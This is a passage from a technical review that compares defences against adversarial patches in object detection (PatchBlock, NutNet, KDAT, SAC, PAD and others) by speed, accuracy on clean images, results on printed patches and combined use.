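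1. Cut the image into windows about 50 pixels wide and compute how much information each window shares with its neighbours.
2. Pick out unusual windows with an isolation forest. This is a set of decision trees that repeatedly split the windows into groups. An unusual window ends up alone after few splits.
3. Rebuild each unusual window from its strongest patterns only, keeping 85 to 90% of the information. This is meant to spoil the patch without blanking out the area.

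The first step uses mutual information, as PAD does, but Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that it is abnormally high in windows on a patch. This finding fits PAD's published formulas better than its designers' reasoning that a patch shares little with its surroundings.

PatchBlock, run before the YOLOv4 detector, took 0.33 seconds per image on a laptop (3.1 frames per second), 0.78 seconds on a Jetson Orin (1.3 frames per second) and 1.38 seconds on the smaller Orin Nano (0.7 frames per second). Both Orins are computers made for robots and cameras. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call these times feasible for real-time use, but that holds only for scenes that change slowly. Their shorter times, from 0.07 to 0.32 seconds, are for image classification at 224 by 224 pixels. The detector's images have about 3.4 times as many pixels, and PatchBlock took roughly four times as long on them.

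Running the defence and the detector in parallel doesn't remove this limit, because the detector still has to wait for the next cleaned image. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore process two to four images at once. Even if four images took no longer than one, the Orin Nano would process only about three frames per second. PatchBlock was faster than Jedi, taking 0.32 seconds per image instead of 1.13, and used about a third of the energy. NutNet, which has 5,000 parameters, would have been a more demanding comparison.

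PatchBlock raised the detector's score under attack from 14.28% to 92.86% on INRIA-Person, and from 17.07% to 100% on CASIA, a dataset of people walking. These percentages match 2/14, 13/14 and 7/41, so the tests may have involved very few people. The scores on clean images are for the detector without PatchBlock, so the claim that the defence causes minimal loss of accuracy on clean images is untested for detection.

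### When the mask covers the wrong thing

A filter that mistakes a patterned shirt for a patch paints over the shirt, and the detector then has to recognise the person from the head and legs. If the confidence falls below the threshold, the system misses a person who isn't wearing a patch. Even if the detector still finds the person, its box may be too small. Suppose a person is 200 pixels tall and the filter covers everything below the chest, leaving 90 pixels visible. A box drawn tightly around the visible part has an IoU of 0.45 with the true box, so it counts as both a false alarm and a missed person.

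How much this matters depends on how often attacks happen. The next table uses the COCO results in *AntiStyler*, averaged over three attacks, and shows how many points of mAP each defence gained or lost. The break-even share is the proportion of images that must contain a patch for the gain on attacked images to equal the loss on clean ones.

| Defence | Faster R-CNN, clean | Faster R-CNN, attacked | Break-even share | DETR, clean |
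|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDAT | +0.3 | +12.4 | 0% | −0.5 |
| SAC | 0.0 | +9.3 | 0% | −0.4 |
| AntiStyler | −0.2 | +15.6 | 1% | +0.4 |
| ObjectSeeker | −0.9 | +8.6 | 9% | −1.0 |
| NAPGuard | −3.0 | +11.1 | 21% | −1.8 |
| PAD | −8.3 | +12.4 | 40% | −3.8 |
| LGS | −7.7 | +7.8 | 50% | −7.5 |
| NutNet | −8.7 | +7.4 | 54% | −3.8 |
| DIFFender | −14.9 | +3.1 | 83% | −14.9 |

On Faster R-CNN, NutNet would be worth running only if more than half of the images contained a patch. This calculation undervalues NutNet in one respect, because it treats all misses as equally serious. Missing an intruder with a patch defeats the main purpose of a security camera, while missing one passer-by in a single frame may not matter. Still, few cameras record a patch in even 1% of their images, and the published comparisons tend to obscure this. *AntiStyler*, for example, reports a mean of the clean and attacked scores,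 which amounts to assuming that half of all images contain a patch.

Mistaken masks occasionally improve detection. AntiStyler slightly raised DETR's score on clean images, although the masks were often far from the objects that DETR then detected better. Covering a distracting background may make the rest of the scene easier to interpret, but the gain is too small to rely on.

#### NutNet's 0.4%

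Lin and colleagues report that NutNet reduces performance on clean images by only 0.4%, but in the supplement to *AntiStyler*, NutNet lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP from 51.6 to 42.4 on the clean versions of the images used for one attack.

The first figure is for people on INRIA-Person. Four of the six detectors lost between 0.5 and 1.9 points of AP there, while YOLOv2 gained 2.1 and DETR gained 6.7. The average is a loss of 0.4 points without DETR and a gain of 0.8 with it. Faster R-CNN lost only 0.5 points, so a weakness in that detector can't fully explain a drop of 9.2.

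The difference between detecting people and detecting 80 kinds of object probably explains some of it. COCO contains many small things, such as cutlery and distant animals, and a wrongly masked block 13 pixels wide can cover most of one. Lin and colleagues also tested NutNet on COCO, where YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 lost 0.3, 1.9 and 1.4 points of mAP. These losses are larger on average than those for people but far smaller than nine points.

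NutNet's effect on clean-image accuracy also depends on its settings. In the block-size test on clean COCO images, YOLOv3 lost 1.8 points with 13-pixel blocks and none with 52-pixel blocks. When Lin and colleagues used the coarse block mask without the fine pixel mask, YOLOv3's mAP fell from 51.3 to 43.2, a loss about as large as the one in question. The *AntiStyler* tests used NutNet's published code and weights, but NutNet may have masked far too much if the thresholds or the image size didn't suit Faster R-CNN.

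The choice of images may have widened the gap further. The clean images in the *AntiStyler* tests are the ones on which the attack later succeeded, so they may contain more objects that the detector barely recognises. A small test set also makes mAP less stable. If a class has only two objects in the test set, failing to detect one can lower mAP over 80 classes by about 0.6 points.

The drop also depends on the detector, as NutNet lowered DETR's mAP by only 2.1 points on the corresponding images. The 0.4% figure fairly summarises the results for detecting people with five detectors, but it is a poor basis for predicting results on other kinds of object.

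### What retraining costs on clean images

Retraining doesn't mask any of the image, so it can't cover the wrong area, but changing the detector's weights can reduce its accuracy on clean images. The KDAT paper by Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues gives clean scores for plain adversarial training and for Ad-YOLO, which they retrained on the same kind of detector. The three COCO rows give scores on the clean images that belong to each attack, with Faster R-CNN as the detector throughout.

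| Images | No defence | Adversarial training | Ad-YOLO | KDAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, DPatch | 48.3 | 35.1 | 38.4 | 50.6 |
| COCO, Google | 51.9 | 30.8 | 37.9 | 50.1 |
| COCO, M-PGD | 49.6 | 38.3 | 41.3 | 52.0 |
| INRIA-Person | 95.1 | 84.0 | 75.0 | 96.1 |
| Superstore | 96.9 | 94.6 | 92.7 | 95.6 |

On the Google images, adversarial training lowered scores by 21 points on clean images and raised them by fewer than four on attacked ones, a worse trade-off than with any filter in the earlier table. DETR's clean scores changed much less, by −1.0, +2.4 and −1.1 points, so adversarial training doesn't always cause a large loss.

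Lin and colleagues saw a similar drop with YOLOv3, whose clean mAP on COCO fell from 51.3 to 27.5 after training on patches and to 28.2 after training on faint noise. Both groups were comparing adversarial training with their own methods, so neither had much reason to tune it carefully.

KDAT avoids most of the loss in clean accuracy because its student also learns to match the original detector on clean images. Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues claim that it improves clean scores by two to four points, which is true of five of the six COCO results. In the later *AntiStyler* tests, clean scores changed by an average of +0.3 points on Faster R-CNN and −0.5 on DETR, so it seems safer to expect no change.

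An operator can switch off a filter that masks too much, or raise its threshold. They can undo a bad retraining only by restoring the old weights, which also removes the protection that the retraining added.

### Printed patches

A printed patch reaches the detector through a camera, which blurs it, shifts its colours and captures it at an angle. Zheng and colleagues printed 30 kinds of patch and took 540 frames with a phone, at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres, at angles of up to 90 degrees to either side and under five light levels.

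Patches worked best up close. Person AP rose from about 60 at the shortest distance to 85 at 9 metres, where the camera records less of the pattern. The defences did worst when the patch was within 30 degrees of facing the camera, with AP 30 to 50% lower than at other angles. A frontal view is best for the attacker because a patch turned 60 degrees away appears half as wide. A camera above an entrance has this frontal view of people walking towards it.

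More light weakened the attacks and helped the defences. This seems to conflict with Lin and colleagues' argument that NutNet's failures in poor light hardly matter because patches are weak there. Both findings may be right if the benchmark's dimmest setting was still much brighter than the photographs in which NutNet failed, but nobody can dismiss those failures without measuring them. The test used 540 frames for 30 patches, or only 18 per patch, so it shows general tendencies but gives little evidence about any particular patch.

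Defences that did well on pasted patches generally did well on printed ones too. The exception was PAD, which did worse than many of the others on printed patches. It still found the patches, but it also often mistook people for patches and removed them, perhaps because a person standing in front of a plain wall looks as unrelated to the background as a patch does.

Lin and colleagues filmed printed patches with YOLOv2 as the detector, for at least 40 seconds each. The attack succeeded in these shares of the frames:

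| Patch | Without NutNet | With NutNet |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch, hides a person | 83.0% | 0.7% |
| Naturalistic, hides a person | 39.0% | 1.0% |
| PAPatch, meant to hide everything | 74.9% | 0.3% |
| Imitates a stop sign | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| Imitates a person | 98.7% | 5.6% |

These results are better than NutNet's scores on pasted patches. One reason may be that when NutNet covers a sheet 40 or 50 centimetres wide, much of a nearby person remains visible. Forty seconds of video contain 1,200 frames, but these are weaker evidence than 1,200 independent tests, because neighbouring frames are almost identical and a single film shows only one patch in one setting.

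#### Two results for the same shop products

Results on Superstore, the set of photographed shop products, are contradictory. According to the supplement to *AntiStyler*, every defence lowered Faster R-CNN's score on clean images, and only AntiStyler improved it on attacked images, where the others had no effect.

Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues had earlier used the same detector and dataset and found clear differences:

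| Defence | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9 | 56.8 |
| Adversarial training | 94.6 | 31.3 |
| Ad-YOLO | 92.7 | 53.7 |
| KDAT | 95.6 | 78.8 |
| SAC | 96.9 | 56.8 |
| LGS | 79.5 | 61.8 |
| ObjectSeeker | 98.7 | 68.1 |
| PAD | 64.9 | 49.3 |

Here ObjectSeeker gained 11 points on attacked images and LGS gained 5. ObjectSeeker also did slightly better on clean images, which contradicts the other half of the later result. The disagreement may come from the settings, which Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues chose for every defence on validation images, or from chance. The test set has 30 attacked photographs, and they set aside a third of it for choosing settings, which would leave about 20. With so few, one product more or less can shift the score by several points.

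Some of the differences are too large to be caused by one or two photographs. PAD lowered the score on clean images by 32 points, probably because product packaging is the kind of bright printed pattern that looks out of place in its surroundings. With printed patches, the detector retrained by plain adversarial training scored 25 points lower than the original. SAC changed neither the clean nor the attacked score, which suggests that it found hardly any of the patches.

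### A filter in front of a retrained detector

A defender can use both approaches by running a filter in front of a retrained detector. Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, who believe they were the first to test combinations of patch defences, put inference-time defences in front of detectors tuned with KDAT. Of these, SAC helped most. On Faster R-CNN, KDAT and SAC together did better than any existing defence alone, with an average gain of 10% on both clean and attacked images.

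SAC and KDAT probably complement each other. If SAC misses a patch, the detector behind it has still been trained to resist patches. When SAC does find a patch, it leaves a black shape much like those in KDAT's masked training images, so the retrained detector may cope better than most with SAC's masks.

The size of the gain is harder to interpret. It can't be ten points of mAP over the undefended detector on attacked images, because KDAT alone gained 13 and KDAT with SAC did better still. If it means 10% more than KDAT alone, mAP would rise from about 33 to 37 on attacked images and from 51 to 56 on clean ones. The increase on attacked images is believable, but the increase on clean images is puzzling. SAC alone left Faster R-CNN's clean scores practically unchanged, and it is hard to see how masking could add five points when there is no patch to mask.

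KDAT adds no processing time, so combining it with SAC should take as long as using SAC with an ordinary detector. Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues measured 58 ms per image for SAC, or 17 frames per second, compared with 43 ms, or 23 frames per second, for the undefended detector. *AntiStyler* reports a slower timing for SAC, which would reduce the combination to 13 frames per second. Likewise, KDAT would take about 4 seconds per image with ObjectSeeker and about 43 seconds with PAD, so SAC is the only filter in their comparison that would be fast enough for video when combined with KDAT.
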